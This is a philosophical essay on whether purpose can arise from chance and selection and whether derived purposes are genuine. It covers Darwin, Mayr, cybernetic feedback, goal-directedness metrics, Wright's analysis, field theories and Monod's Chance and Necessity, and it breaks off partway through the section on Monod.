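# Purpose from Chance and Selection, and Whether Derived Purpose Is Genuine

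## Two questions about purpose in nature

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by what it is for. People often explain tools and human actions this way, and biologists do the same with organs and behaviour. They ask what a gazelle's leap is for, or what feathers were for before birds flew. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether such explanations can be literally true of things that have no mind. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection changed that argument in 1859 but did not end it.

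A heart is for pumping blood. Leaving gods aside, nobody assigned it that task, and most animals that have hearts know nothing about them, yet a heart that fails to pump has something wrong with it. If the purpose belongs to anyone, it presumably belongs to the animal. A thermostat is for keeping a room at a steady temperature, but its purpose seems borrowed. The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out in a 1988 book, excerpted in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), that the temperature of the house depends on the person who set the thermostat.

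The chess program is the awkward case. Suppose it learned by playing millions of games against itself, while a training procedure adjusted it towards whatever won. Its makers wanted a strong player, but they chose none of its moves and may be unable to say why it has just given up a bishop. The sacrifice has a purpose, perhaps an attack on the king, but it is not obvious whether that purpose belongs to the makers, to the program or to nobody.

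Such cases raise two questions. The first, about origin, is whether purposes can arise where there were none before. The second, about status, is whether a purpose that comes from selection or a maker is a real purpose of the thing that has it.

Answering one question leaves the other open. If a blind process produced hearts, and hearts really are for pumping, then purposes can arise from what had none. But pumping might be the animal's own end, or it might just be the effect that helped its ancestors pass on their genes. If instead a god made every animal and gave each its ends, then no purpose arose from what had none, but it is still unsettled whether those ends are the animal's own. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas compared things without thought to an arrow that reaches its mark through the archer's intention. INTERS's *Finalism* (2009), an encyclopedia article sympathetic to theism,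 uses the same comparison. The arrow seems to have no end of its own. But a woman whose father taught her to want to play the cello really wants to play it, even though that want also came from someone else.

Deciding whether derived purposes are genuine also does not settle how purpose began. Someone who denies that they are genuine must still explain where the original purposes came from, and someone who accepts that they are genuine has not shown that any of them arose without a giver. Mayr classifies a process as goal-directed if a program controls it, regardless of whether the program came from one lucky mutation, slow selection or learning.

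### Function, goal and aboutness

*Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) defines a teleological explanation as one that connects a thing with a state of a system to which it contributes, and gives that contribution as the reason the thing is there. For example, animals have kidneys because kidneys regulate the salt in the blood, but no similar explanation applies to a falling stone.

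A function is what a part or trait is for, not just something it happens to do. The heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps, but only pumping is its function. Noses are useful for holding up glasses, but only by accident, a standard example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Function is also not quite the same as design. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, point out that a rock on a desk can have the function of holding down papers although nobody shaped it for that. They think the same holds in nature. In their example, scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but the paws are not designed for scratching unless selection modified them to scratch better.

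A goal is a state that behaviour tends towards even when something disturbs it. A mammal keeps its temperature within a few degrees of normal by sweating and widening the blood vessels of its skin in the heat, and by shivering in the cold. Something can have a function without having a goal. The human hand has the function of grasping, but as Ayala notes, it is not a self-regulating mechanism in the usual sense.

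Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. The term covers beliefs, fears and goals as well as intentions. A belief that it will rain is about rain, even if the day turns out dry. A printed weather forecast is also about rain, though perhaps only because people read it that way. The philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett disagreed over whether all aboutness is derived from something else, as the forecast's may be.

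The everyday word "purpose" covers all of these, but some writers use it more narrowly. INTERS reserves it for conscious projects, and Ayala treats conscious anticipation of an end as one category of teleology, alongside self-regulation and structures fitted to a task. On the narrow usage, evolution by definition produced no purposes until it produced conscious animals. The broad usage, which allows hearts as well as people to have purposes, leaves the question open.

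### Selection without foresight

Natural selection requires that individuals in a population vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. These variants become more common. New variation comes ultimately from mutation, a change in the hereditary material. Ayala explains that mutations are random in the sense that they occur regardless of what the organism needs, and that most of them are harmful. Future needs do not guide the process, because the conditions an animal's descendants will meet cannot affect how many young it raises now. Most species in the fossil record died out without successors.

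Ayala gives a laboratory example. A culture of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* grows in a few hours to between two and three billion cells. About one cell in a hundred million mutates to resist the antibiotic streptomycin, so the culture should hold between twenty and thirty resistant cells. When streptomycin is added, only those cells survive, and some hours later their descendants number billions. The strain also needs the amino acid histidine in its medium, and a mutation that removes this need occurs in about four cells in a hundred million. When the resistant bacteria are moved to a plate with streptomycin but no histidine, about a hundred of them start colonies, and cells with both mutations become common. If both mutations had to occur in the same cell at once, the odds would be about four in ten million billion, and roughly one in a million cultures of the original size would contain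 such a cell.

The experimenter chose the two media, so the process involved some foresight. But the case does establish the arithmetic of how mutations accumulate, and the mutations themselves arose independently of the experimenter's plan.

Ayala is willing to call selection itself end-directed because it results in more efficient reproduction. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, rejects this because selection starts afresh in every generation, often leads into dead ends, and produces changes that can be judged improvements only in hindsight. Mayr's position is stronger by Ayala's own test. Ayala counts a feature as teleological if it is useful to the system that has it and if that usefulness explains why it is there, but usefulness does not explain why selection exists. The two biologists largely agree, however, about the products of selection. In the passages that Junger copied,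 Mayr writes that a bird setting out on migration acts purposefully and that natural selection does not, so he in effect answers yes to the question of origin.

### Ends before and after Darwin

Plato's *Timaeus* presents the universe as the work of a divine Craftsman, who looks to an eternal model and imposes mathematical order on chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005) stresses that, for Plato, the good arrangement of the parts results from deliberation. On this view, living things are artefacts whose purposes come from their maker, much as a thermostat's purpose comes from the householder's wishes.

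Aristotle located the ends of natural things within the things themselves. In *Physics, Book II*, he says that natural things have an internal principle of motion and rest, which a bed or a coat, considered as such, lacks. Swallows build nests, spiders make webs, and plants send down roots for nourishment, all for an end and without inquiry or deliberation. He thought it absurd to deny purpose merely because one cannot see an agent deliberating. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he argued, ships would grow. He preferred to compare nature to a doctor who treats himself, because the source of the change is also the thing that benefits. Since he took the kinds of animals to have always existed, he did not need to explain how their ends began. He therefore gives a firm answer about the status of natural purpose but hardly any about its origin. Immanuel Kant returned to inner ends of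 this sort in 1790, in his account of organisms as natural purposes.

Plato's side of the contrast reached Darwin through William Paley, the English clergyman whose *Natural Theology* appeared in 1802. Paley's main example was the eye. It has a series of transparent lenses, a black membrane behind them (the only one in the body) at exactly the distance where the refracted rays meet, and a large nerve running from there to the brain. Paley thought it absurd to suppose that mere chance had put these together, and concluded that there must have been a designer. His argument works only if chance and design are the only possible explanations. Ayala agrees with Paley about chance, and holds that mutation alone could never have produced an eye, even in three billion years. But selection is another possible explanation, in which variants arise by chance while their persistence is far from random.

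Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished teleology or given it a natural basis. Lennox (1993), in *Darwin was a Teleologist*, reproduces a chart of their views by the historian John Beatty. The botanist Asa Gray praised Darwin for promoting teleology, while the anatomist Albert von Kölliker blamed him for it. Thomas Huxley praised him for undermining teleology, and the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer blamed him for doing so. Huxley's first impression of the *Origin of Species* was that teleology, as commonly understood, had received its "deathblow". Gray wrote in *Nature* in 1874 that Darwin had done science a great service by bringing teleology back. Darwin replied in a letter to Gray of 5 June 1874, "What you say about teleology pleases me especially".

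The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because Darwin wrote it to thank Gray, who, unlike him, saw divine design behind evolution. Mayr holds that Darwin gave up teleology soon after he adopted natural selection, and attributes his later teleological remarks to careless language, particularly in letters.

Lennox's stronger evidence is a paper on primroses and cowslips that Darwin read to the Linnean Society. These plants come in two forms, one with a long style (the stalk of the female organ) and one with a short style. Darwin's experiments showed that crosses between the forms were more fertile than crosses within a form. Crossing also gives more vigorous offspring, so selection would spread any variation that encouraged it. Darwin concluded that the two forms exist because they promote crossing, and he called this their "final cause", Aristotle's term for an end. *Darwin teleologist?*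 (2010) likewise cites Darwin's book on orchids against Huxley's verdict.

Lennox also argues that people who deny this assume serious teleology must appeal either to a divine plan or to an inner vital force. Since selection appeals to neither, they conclude that Darwin was no teleologist. Lennox rejects the assumption. He argues that if a trait is present because of the advantage it brought, its effect helps explain its presence, and that is a teleological explanation. Both sides agree that there was no designer, that future outcomes did not cause traits to evolve, and that traits spread because of what they did. They disagree about whether a trait that is there because of what it did is therefore there *for* that.

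### Mayr's four worries

Biologists have found the language of purpose hard to give up, though doing so would let them avoid the dispute. William Harvey said that wondering why there were valves in the veins led him to discover the circulation of the blood, and Mayr remarks that many physiological discoveries began with a question of that form. The objections to such questions still need answers. Mayr listed them as traditional objections that any acceptable teleological language must avoid, and he thought his own could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces his list to four.

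1. Teleology brings in vital forces. Henri Bergson's *élan vital* and Hans Driesch's "entelechy" were supposed to steer living matter from beyond physics and chemistry. Mayr's own wording is broader and covers any theological or metaphysical doctrine that nobody can verify. He replies that a Darwinian who uses teleological language endorses no such doctrine.
2. Teleology requires backward causation. If a turtle swims ashore in order to lay her eggs, the egg-laying seems to cause the swimming before it has happened. Mayr answers that the goal does not lie in the future. A program encodes it, and the program is a material thing that exists before the turtle sets out.
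3. Teleology conflicts with mechanism. An explanation that fits living things and fails to fit stones looked to many critics like a retreat from physics. According to Mayr, every step in the running of a program obeys physical law, and stones simply have no programs.
4. Teleology attributes mind where there is none. "Purposive" is a word for people who plan, and a root does not plan. Mayr's remedy was to speak of goal-directed behaviour, as a plain description, and by 1992 he was avoiding "purpose" and "intention" for animals and plants.

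Allen and Bekoff add a fifth worry, that claims about function may be impossible to test. They think vital forces are no longer an issue for most biologists, but that the other worries still have merit.

Mayr's replies rely heavily on the notion of a program, especially his reply about backward causation. That reply is otherwise a good one, since a cause already present in the cell is an ordinary cause. But when he describes how a program directs behaviour, he says that the end point is "foreseen" in it, and DNA does not foresee anything in the way a traveller foresees arriving. If the word is meant literally, the fourth worry returns. If it is a figure of speech, Mayr still has to explain what makes a stretch of DNA, or the setting on a dial, specify one outcome as a goal, when a dropped stone only ends up at the bottom of the well.

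## What makes behaviour goal-directed

A stone dropped down a well ends up at the bottom, and a room with a thermostat ends up at 20 degrees, but only the thermostat corrects for interference. If someone opens a window, it switches the heating back on, while a stone that lodges on a ledge halfway down stays there. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow treated this kind of correction as the mark of purpose. Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

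### Control by error

Rosenblueth and his co-authors look at behaviour from outside, as a relation between what acts on an object and how the object responds. They first define behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. They admit this is vague and make it more precise with negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next. Signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

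Many machines fail this test. A clock is orderly and useful, but its hands do not move toward any final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target passes the test, and the essay calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

Suppose the torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines, and the ship lies 40 degrees to the right of its course. Once a second, the steering gear measures this angle and turns the torpedo by half of it. The error falls to 20 degrees, then 10, then 5. The ship then turns away, which adds 20 degrees and brings the error to 25. The next corrections reduce it to 12.5 degrees, then about 6, then about 3. The gear responds to the new angle exactly as it did to the old one, without any forecast of the ship's turn. A shell already in the air would have stayed on its original course.

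If the gear turns the torpedo by *k* times the error each time, the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. When *k* is 0.5, the error halves. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the torpedo overshoots by less each time and settles on course. When *k* is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. At 2.5, an error of 40 degrees to the right becomes 60 to the left, then 90 to the right, then 135 to the left, and the torpedo misses.

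Rosenblueth and colleagues describe growing swings of this sort in a machine that follows a moving light, and the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient has no obvious symptoms at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This comparison is the essay's best evidence for treating animals and machines alike, because a similar fault in the control loop would explain both failures.

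The account also removes the worry about backward causation without needing Mayr's program, since the present error causes each turn. The whole process can be deterministic. The account also covers prediction. A cat running towards where the mouse is going to be extrapolates that position from where the mouse is and has been.

A snake striking at a frog fits this account less well. The strike is too fast for signals from the eye to alter it midway, so the essay classes it as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But the essay also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. If signals before the movement are enough, a carefully aimed gun seems purposeful too. The snake supports Mayr's view, as reported by Okasha (2022) in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, that feedback merely made goal-directed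 processes more precise and that what mattered was the mechanism that started them.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers tried to say what all goal-directed behaviour has in common. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) stressed flexible adjustment to a target, and R. B. Braithwaite (1953) stressed that the behaviour reaches its end under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel built both ideas into his own account in the 1970s. Two terms remain in use: persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent.

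McShea and Babcock (2024) point out in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that a ball deflected by a gust of wind does not return to its old path, whereas a bacterium swimming towards food is constantly knocked off course and recovers. Reaching a goal from different starting points is also not quite the same as reaching it by different means, which *Mind Everywhere*, a framework for goal-directedness in biology, lists separately as "diversity". Newt cells, for instance, can build a kidney tubule either by communicating with one another or by bending their internal skeletons.

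Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the thing closer to its goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. On an open line R is one half, so random wandering scores 0 and unbroken progress scores 1. For plasticity they plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and take Q = 1/S, where S is the slope. Something that always heads straight for its goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. If every extra metre of distance adds two metres of path, it scores 0.5.

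They applied the formulas to *E. coli* swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so roughly 52 moves in 100 went the right way. Plasticity was 0.71 for one arbitrary finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient. They also had a person use one fingertip to search forty times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. At moderate distances the person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and was highest within about ten centimetres of the source, where the finger could feel the warmth. The person's plasticity was only 0.18.

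These scores do not show that the bacteria were better than a human at finding things, because the tasks were different and the bacterial plasticity scores include only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. More usefully, the person scored higher on one measure and lower on the other, which shows that the two need not rise together. Lee and McShea suggest that goal-directedness may be a composite, as intelligence may be. Applying their formulas requires already knowing where the goal is, and they do not offer them as a test of whether something has a goal.

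### Where the criteria fail

A ball in a bowl shows why such a test is needed. Most people who write about goals do not think the ball has one, yet it returns to the bottom when nudged and gets there from any point on the side. In a bowl of thick syrup, it would roll straight down without overshooting, and so score a perfect 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria.

The 1943 essay can exclude the ball in the bowl because it counts only "active" behaviour as purposeful, and in active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy. But it also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a bird soaring home to its nest surely has a goal. Nagel instead required that the parts of the system be able to vary independently, so that a change in one can compensate for a change in another. A thermostat meets this requirement because someone could cut the wire to its boiler,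 leaving the room cold and the boiler off. The ball does not, because there is no separate connection to break between its position and the force that pushes it back. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. It does identify a real feature of thermostats, but the distinction is not sharp, since someone could also change how the force depends on the ball's position by bending the bowl.

Searches for things that do not exist pose a different problem. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have looked for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, neither of which could have sent back any signal to guide the search. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up. In 1984 Douglas Ehring raised a related difficulty for Nagel's version, which requires a system to be able to adjust itself to reach its goal. No system can do this if the goal is impossible.

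The thermostat suggests how behaviour can be directed at a goal that may never exist. On a cold night a weak boiler may never heat the room to 20 degrees, but it keeps running because the thermostat responds to the difference between a thermometer reading and a setting, both of which exist. Perhaps the knight looking for the Grail likewise compares each cup with a description and rides on when it doesn't match. But then the description determines the goal, so the account must include something inside the knight that represents what he is looking for. Okasha thinks adding this inner state is the most promising way to repair the account. The state need not be conscious, but it must represent the goal and help produce the behaviour. This works well for people and some animals, but it is harder to apply to a tadpole growing into a frog, because it seems to require that genes represent frogs.

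Experiments can sometimes show whether such a state guides an animal's behaviour. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for rats that have learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter trains the rat to dislike the reward, then gives it the lever again. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops was apparently pressing to get the reward. Dickinson argues that rats can pass this test. Experiments can also reveal a simpler explanation for behaviour that looks planned. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the ground beforehand as if planning a route. Experiments traced the detours to a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view.

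Finally, a system can tend towards several states at once. A thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees, but it also holds its own sensor at 20 degrees and keeps the radiators warm. Its ordinary behaviour does not reveal which of these is the goal. A lamp placed beside the sensor makes the room go cold, which suggests that the thermostat was regulating the sensor's temperature, though the householder would still say it is for heating the room. A definition could appeal to what a system would do in such altered conditions, but Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, finds it difficult to write one that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial.

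Okasha takes seriously the possibility that goal-directed behaviours share no single property. A salmon's homing and a salamander's regrowth of a limb have quite different explanations, and people readily see purposes where there are none. Perhaps we group such cases together only because they strike us in the same way. That may be true of the whole collection, but it is less convincing for feedback, because the torpedo's angle to the ship controls its rudder whether or not anyone observes it.

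### Wright's analysis and the plankton

The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1972, and at book length in 1976, that behaviour is directed at a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* of that tendency. Foxes chase hares because it sometimes gets them a meal, not because it makes them hot, though it does both, so only the meal is the goal.

The "because" refers to the tendency that chasing already has to get food, not to a future meal, which the fox may never get. A tendency cannot produce behaviour by itself, so something has to connect the two. In the fox, the link might be ancestors that ate because they chased, or the animal's own earlier successes. In the torpedo, the link is the engineers, who chose a steering gear that tends to bring torpedo and ship together. Wright also analysed the functions of organs in a similar way.

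Wright's analysis correctly implies that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is not goal-directed. The ball rolls down whatever slope it is on, and would settle in a dent in the side of the bowl if there were one. Rolling usually takes it to the bottom, but that is not why it rolls. The analysis can also account for a salmon whose home stream has dried up, because swimming upstream is the kind of behaviour that has tended to get salmon home. An alchemist trying to make the philosopher's stone is a harder case. Heating lead has no tendency to produce the stone, so such a tendency cannot explain why she heats it. She heats it because she believes it will work. Belief seems to explain human action generally, even when the belief is true, so Wright's formula fits the behaviour of animals such as foxes better than human action.

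In a 1973 paper Wright used freshwater plankton to show that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. The plankton move up and down each day. According to Wright, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and experiments with artificial lights can confirm this. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

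Okasha corrects the biology in this example. He notes that light is the main cue, but that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit and the leading hypothesis is escape from predators. The example still works with that change, though he limits what it proves. If reaching the goal causes the benefit, then reaching the goal also helps the animal, and biologists can call it the function. Goal and function are clearly distinct only when they merely tend to occur together.

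The plankton are also a problem for Wright's own formula. If they migrate because migrating kept their ancestors away from predators, then the movement occurs because it tends to avoid predators, and avoiding predators should be its goal. Constant light is the goal only if "because" refers to whatever steers the plankton now, which is very close to feedback. It seems better to identify a behaviour's goal by what controls it now and its function by its history.

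A behaviour's function may benefit a creature other than the one performing it. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle. If the climb has a function, it benefits the fluke rather than the ant.

### Guidance from a surrounding field

In Duke University's *Teleology*, the biologist Daniel McShea argues that natural selection explains where goal-directed systems came from but not what guides their behaviour, since selection does not steer a bacterium while it is swimming. He proposes that a larger structure, which he calls a field, always surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it.

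*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives the example of sea turtles, which use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. The field is present wherever a turtle starts, which accounts for plasticity, and wherever it strays, which accounts for persistence. The turtle's brain also matters, but as a mechanism that responds to the field's guidance. Dung beetles steer by the Milky Way as they roll their dung away from the pile. When researchers fitted them with small shields that blocked the night sky, the beetles lost their direction.

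The term "field" is used more broadly here than in physics. Caribou in Alaska move towards places with fewer mosquitoes, and Babcock and McShea count the mosquito population, which weighs about 96 million pounds at its summer peak, as the field that directs the herd. A field can also be inside the organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. In an embryo, for example, chemical gradients spanning many cells direct what each cell does.

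This account explains well how a turtle can recover from a wrong turn, but it doesn't fully explain what the turtle's goal is. Babcock and McShea say that the field is the turtle's only source of information about the path to the beach. But two turtles that hatched on different beaches can meet in the same patch of ocean and swim off in different directions. The magnetic field around them is the same, so the difference between their goals must be in the turtles.

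The usual objection is that the account counts too many physical processes as teleological. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that it does so because it ignores a distinction drawn earlier by Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. "Terminal" processes move towards equilibrium, as a cooling cup of coffee does. "Targeted" processes use that movement to keep a system away from equilibrium. Living things do this and produce some of their own guidance, so their behaviour is directed towards themselves as well as guided by outside fields. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise ground goals in self-maintenance.

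Babcock and McShea anticipated the general complaint. They accept that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple, and they say the same of the sloping bank that returns rain to a lake. They add that the concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which philosophers of science use freely. It is reasonable to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, but simplicity is the wrong way to measure it. The ball in syrup is just as simple, yet it still shows the highest degree of persistence and plasticity, the features that fields are supposed to explain.

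Babcock and McShea could draw a better reply from another of their papers, *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which distinguishes goal-directedness from self-directedness and holds that a thing is more of an agent the more fields it contains and the more deeply they are nested. They could grant that living things have the further property García-Valdecasas describes, but deny that having a goal requires it. That denial is plausible, because a homing torpedo does nothing to maintain itself and destroys itself when it hits its target. A definition that required self-maintenance would therefore exclude the machine that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took as their model of purpose.

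## Monod's account: reproduction first, purpose later

A bacterium that swims towards food has steering gear, as a homing torpedo does, but no engineer built the bacterium's. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), the French molecular biologist Jacques Monod tried to explain how such equipment could arise in a world that began without purposes. Monod had shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in medicine. When the English translation appeared, The New York Review of Books put the book's French sales at more than 200,000 copies.

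Monod argues that copying came before purpose. Structures that copied themselves faithfully also copied any accidental changes, and the changes that helped the copying became common.

### The argument step by step

Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Science does not explain anything by final causes, meaning ends towards which nature is working. Monod calls this the postulate of objectivity.
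2. Living things plainly carry out projects. An eye captures images, just as a camera does.
3. Biology therefore seems to contradict the postulate on which it rests.
4. Some structures copy themselves faithfully, and they could do so before anything had a purpose.
5. Copying sometimes goes wrong by chance, so the errors do not happen because they will be useful.
6. A structure that copies itself also copies its errors, and errors that help it survive and multiply become more common.
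7. Over many generations, this process turns structures without a purpose into organisms that carry out projects.
8. The contradiction is therefore only apparent. Biology can accept that organisms have projects and explain them without final causes.

The argument works only if the postulate of objectivity is read in its weaker sense, that an explanation can never end with a purpose. On this reading, anyone who says that eyes are for seeing must be able to explain how that came about without appealing to further purposes. The stronger reading, that nothing in nature has a purpose, contradicts the claim that eyes are for seeing, and no history of copying can reconcile the two.

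In the final chapter, Monod presents adopting the postulate as an ethical choice, one that makes objective knowledge a value. He argues that nobody could have established the postulate scientifically, because on its own terms there was no true knowledge before people adopted it. His account of purpose assumes from the outset that evolution serves no higher end, so it cannot prove this, but it can show that someone who makes the same assumption need not deny that eyes are for seeing.

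### Three marks of living things

In the opening chapter, Monod imagines a Martian spacecraft landing in the forest of Fontainebleau, near the village of Barbizon. Its computer has to tell artefacts from natural objects by looking for regular shapes and repeated designs. It correctly classes the houses as artefacts and the rocks as natural, but it also classes quartz crystals and a honeycomb as artefacts. It then does the same with the bees, because the veins in their wings follow the same pattern in every insect. It reports to Mars that Earth has an industry far more advanced than the Martians' own.

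Programming the computer to consider what objects do makes its results even worse. An eye and a camera both have a lens, a diaphragm and light-sensitive material, so the computer classifies both as existing to capture images. Monod agrees, and calls it sterile and arbitrary to deny that the eye fulfils a project as clear as the camera's. He therefore makes teleonomy his first mark of living things, meaning that they have a project, which their structure represents and their activities carry out.

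The camera also passes this test, although its project belongs to the people who made it. Monod points out that by examining the finished camera, the computer could work out what the project was, but not whose it was. To learn that, it would have to study how the camera came into being.

An object's history reveals the other two marks. Outside forces shape a house, a beaver's dam or a honeycomb, whereas a bee takes shape through interactions inside its own growing body. Its surroundings can disrupt this process but cannot direct it. Monod calls this autonomous morphogenesis. The third mark is reproductive invariance, the ability to pass on the information in one's structure almost unchanged. Crystals share both marks to some extent. They take shape from within, and a seed crystal dropped into a solution can determine which of two possible forms will grow there. Monod distinguishes organisms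 from crystals by how much information they transmit, since even the simplest organism transmits far more.

An eye's project is narrower than the animal's, and Monod treats all such narrow projects as fragments of a single one, the preservation and multiplication of the species. He defines a species' "invariance content" as the amount of information that passes from one generation to the next and preserves the species' typical structure. The "teleonomic project" is to transmit that content. The philosopher Francesca Merlin explains in *Monod's conception of chance* (2015) that Monod counts every structure and activity that contributes to this project as teleonomic.

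By this definition, a heart's pumping is teleonomic because it keeps the animal alive long enough to breed, but its thumping is not. However, the definition refers to the species, and selection can favour behaviour that does not benefit the species. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, which makes their mothers fertile again sooner. Selection favours this because he fathers more young, even if the species ends up with fewer lions. The definition works better if it refers to an animal's own lineage.

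Monod soon reduced the three marks to two by dropping autonomous morphogenesis, which he considered a mechanism and not strictly a property. The historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller (2015), in *Doing justice to allosteric regulation*, finds this curious. The remaining marks were invariance, which he attributed to DNA, and teleonomy, which he attributed mainly to proteins. He held that "invariance necessarily precedes teleonomy."

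### The word "teleonomy"

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 to address the worry about backward causation. Some of his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He hoped that a new word would let them describe a system as directed towards an end without implying that the end was a cause.

Mayr took up the word "teleonomic" in 1961 and restricted it to systems that run on a program. Monod widened it again to cover whatever helps a species to transmit its information, and in 1974 Mayr complained that Monod used it as though it meant adaptation. For Monod, a polar bear's fur is teleonomic because it helps the bear to survive and breed. For Mayr, the fur is merely adapted, because keeping warm by having thick fur is not a process that a program steers towards a goal.

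Keller notes that Monod did not expect the new word to solve anything. He still had to explain how things directed towards ends could exist.

### Which kind of chance the argument needs

Monod's explanation starts from errors in copying DNA. These errors can replace one unit of the sequence with another, delete or insert units, or reverse or move longer stretches. He says that they happen by chance, but he uses the word "chance" in several senses.

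With dice and roulette, chance reflects the limits of human control. Monod remarks that a sufficiently precise throwing machine would remove much of the uncertainty. He contrasts this with an accident in which a carpenter called Jones, who is mending a roof, drops his hammer and kills a Dr Brown, who is walking past on his way to an urgent case. Each man's movements may have had definite causes, but the two chains of causes were independent. Monod calls their meeting an "absolute coincidence".

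Monod sees the same independence in mutation. Whatever causes a copying error has nothing to do with what the altered protein will later do in the cell. He adds that a mutation is a quantum-scale event and so may be unpredictable in principle. But he does not rely on this, and says mutations would still be coincidences even if physicists gave up quantum uncertainty.

The argument does not require mutations to be unpredictable. Even if someone could predict every mutation for the next thousand years, none would happen because it was going to be useful, and selection would have the same material to work on. Monod concedes that chance would disappear from the wholly determined universe described by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which the hammer was always going to hit Dr Brown. He concedes more than his argument requires, because even if the death had been certain since the universe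 began, Jones would not have dropped the hammer in order to cause it.

The argument also doesn't need the two chains of causes to be completely independent. Merlin points out that they sometimes aren't, because stress such as heat can both raise the rate of mutation in bacteria and change which mutations are useful. Suppose one mutation in a thousand helps a bacterium survive heat. Among 10,000 mutations, about ten will be helpful. If heat increases the number of mutations tenfold, about a hundred will be helpful, which is still one in a thousand. The heat has produced more mutations of every kind without raising the proportion of useful ones. Merlin thinks Monod would have done better to follow the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who allowed independent chains to have a remote common cause as long as no single law governed both.

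The argument requires mutations to be random only in Ayala's sense, that their usefulness plays no part in causing them, and even this could have exceptions. Keller suggests that mutations might produce mechanisms that control the rate and distribution of later mutations. If selection favoured those mechanisms, a bias towards useful mutations could have arisen from mutations that had no such bias. The bias would threaten the argument only if it had existed from the beginning and had no explanation.

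Biology alone cannot rule out a God who arranged the first causes of the universe so that useful mutations would occur when they were needed, which is close to what Asa Gray believed. Each mutation would still look independent of its use. Monod rules this out with the postulate of objectivity, which he admits is a choice.

He also overstates the role of chance when he calls it the sole source of every innovation in the living world. In a line reproduced by Today in Science History, he says that a totally blind process "can even lead to vision itself", because by definition it can lead to anything. But copying and selection are needed to make vision likely, as Monod explains elsewhere in the book. Random disturbances gradually destroy a stone's structure, whereas the changes they cause in something that copies itself can survive and spread.

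He calls this second stage "necessity", which is also too strong a word. Merlin notes that biologists have treated selection as probabilistic since the 1920s, so two populations that start out the same may end up different. A useful mutation can disappear because the few animals that carry it happen to die young.

Monod's emphasis on chance separates evolution from the growth of an embryo, which reveals what the embryo's genes already contain. According to Monod, thinkers as different as Friedrich Engels and Herbert Spencer thought evolution likewise unfolded a plan present in nature from the start. If Monod is right about mutation, there was no such plan, and the project of seeing did not exist until there were organisms that could see.

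### Control circuits with arbitrary connections

The best example of the process comes from Monod's own field. In the summer of 1959 he spent three weeks dictating a book on how bacteria control their enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. *Enzymatic cybernetics* (Gayon, 2015) describes the manuscript, which Monod never published. In it he hoped biologists would work out the molecular mechanisms in ten to fifteen years. They solved most of the problem in about two, which left the book out of date.

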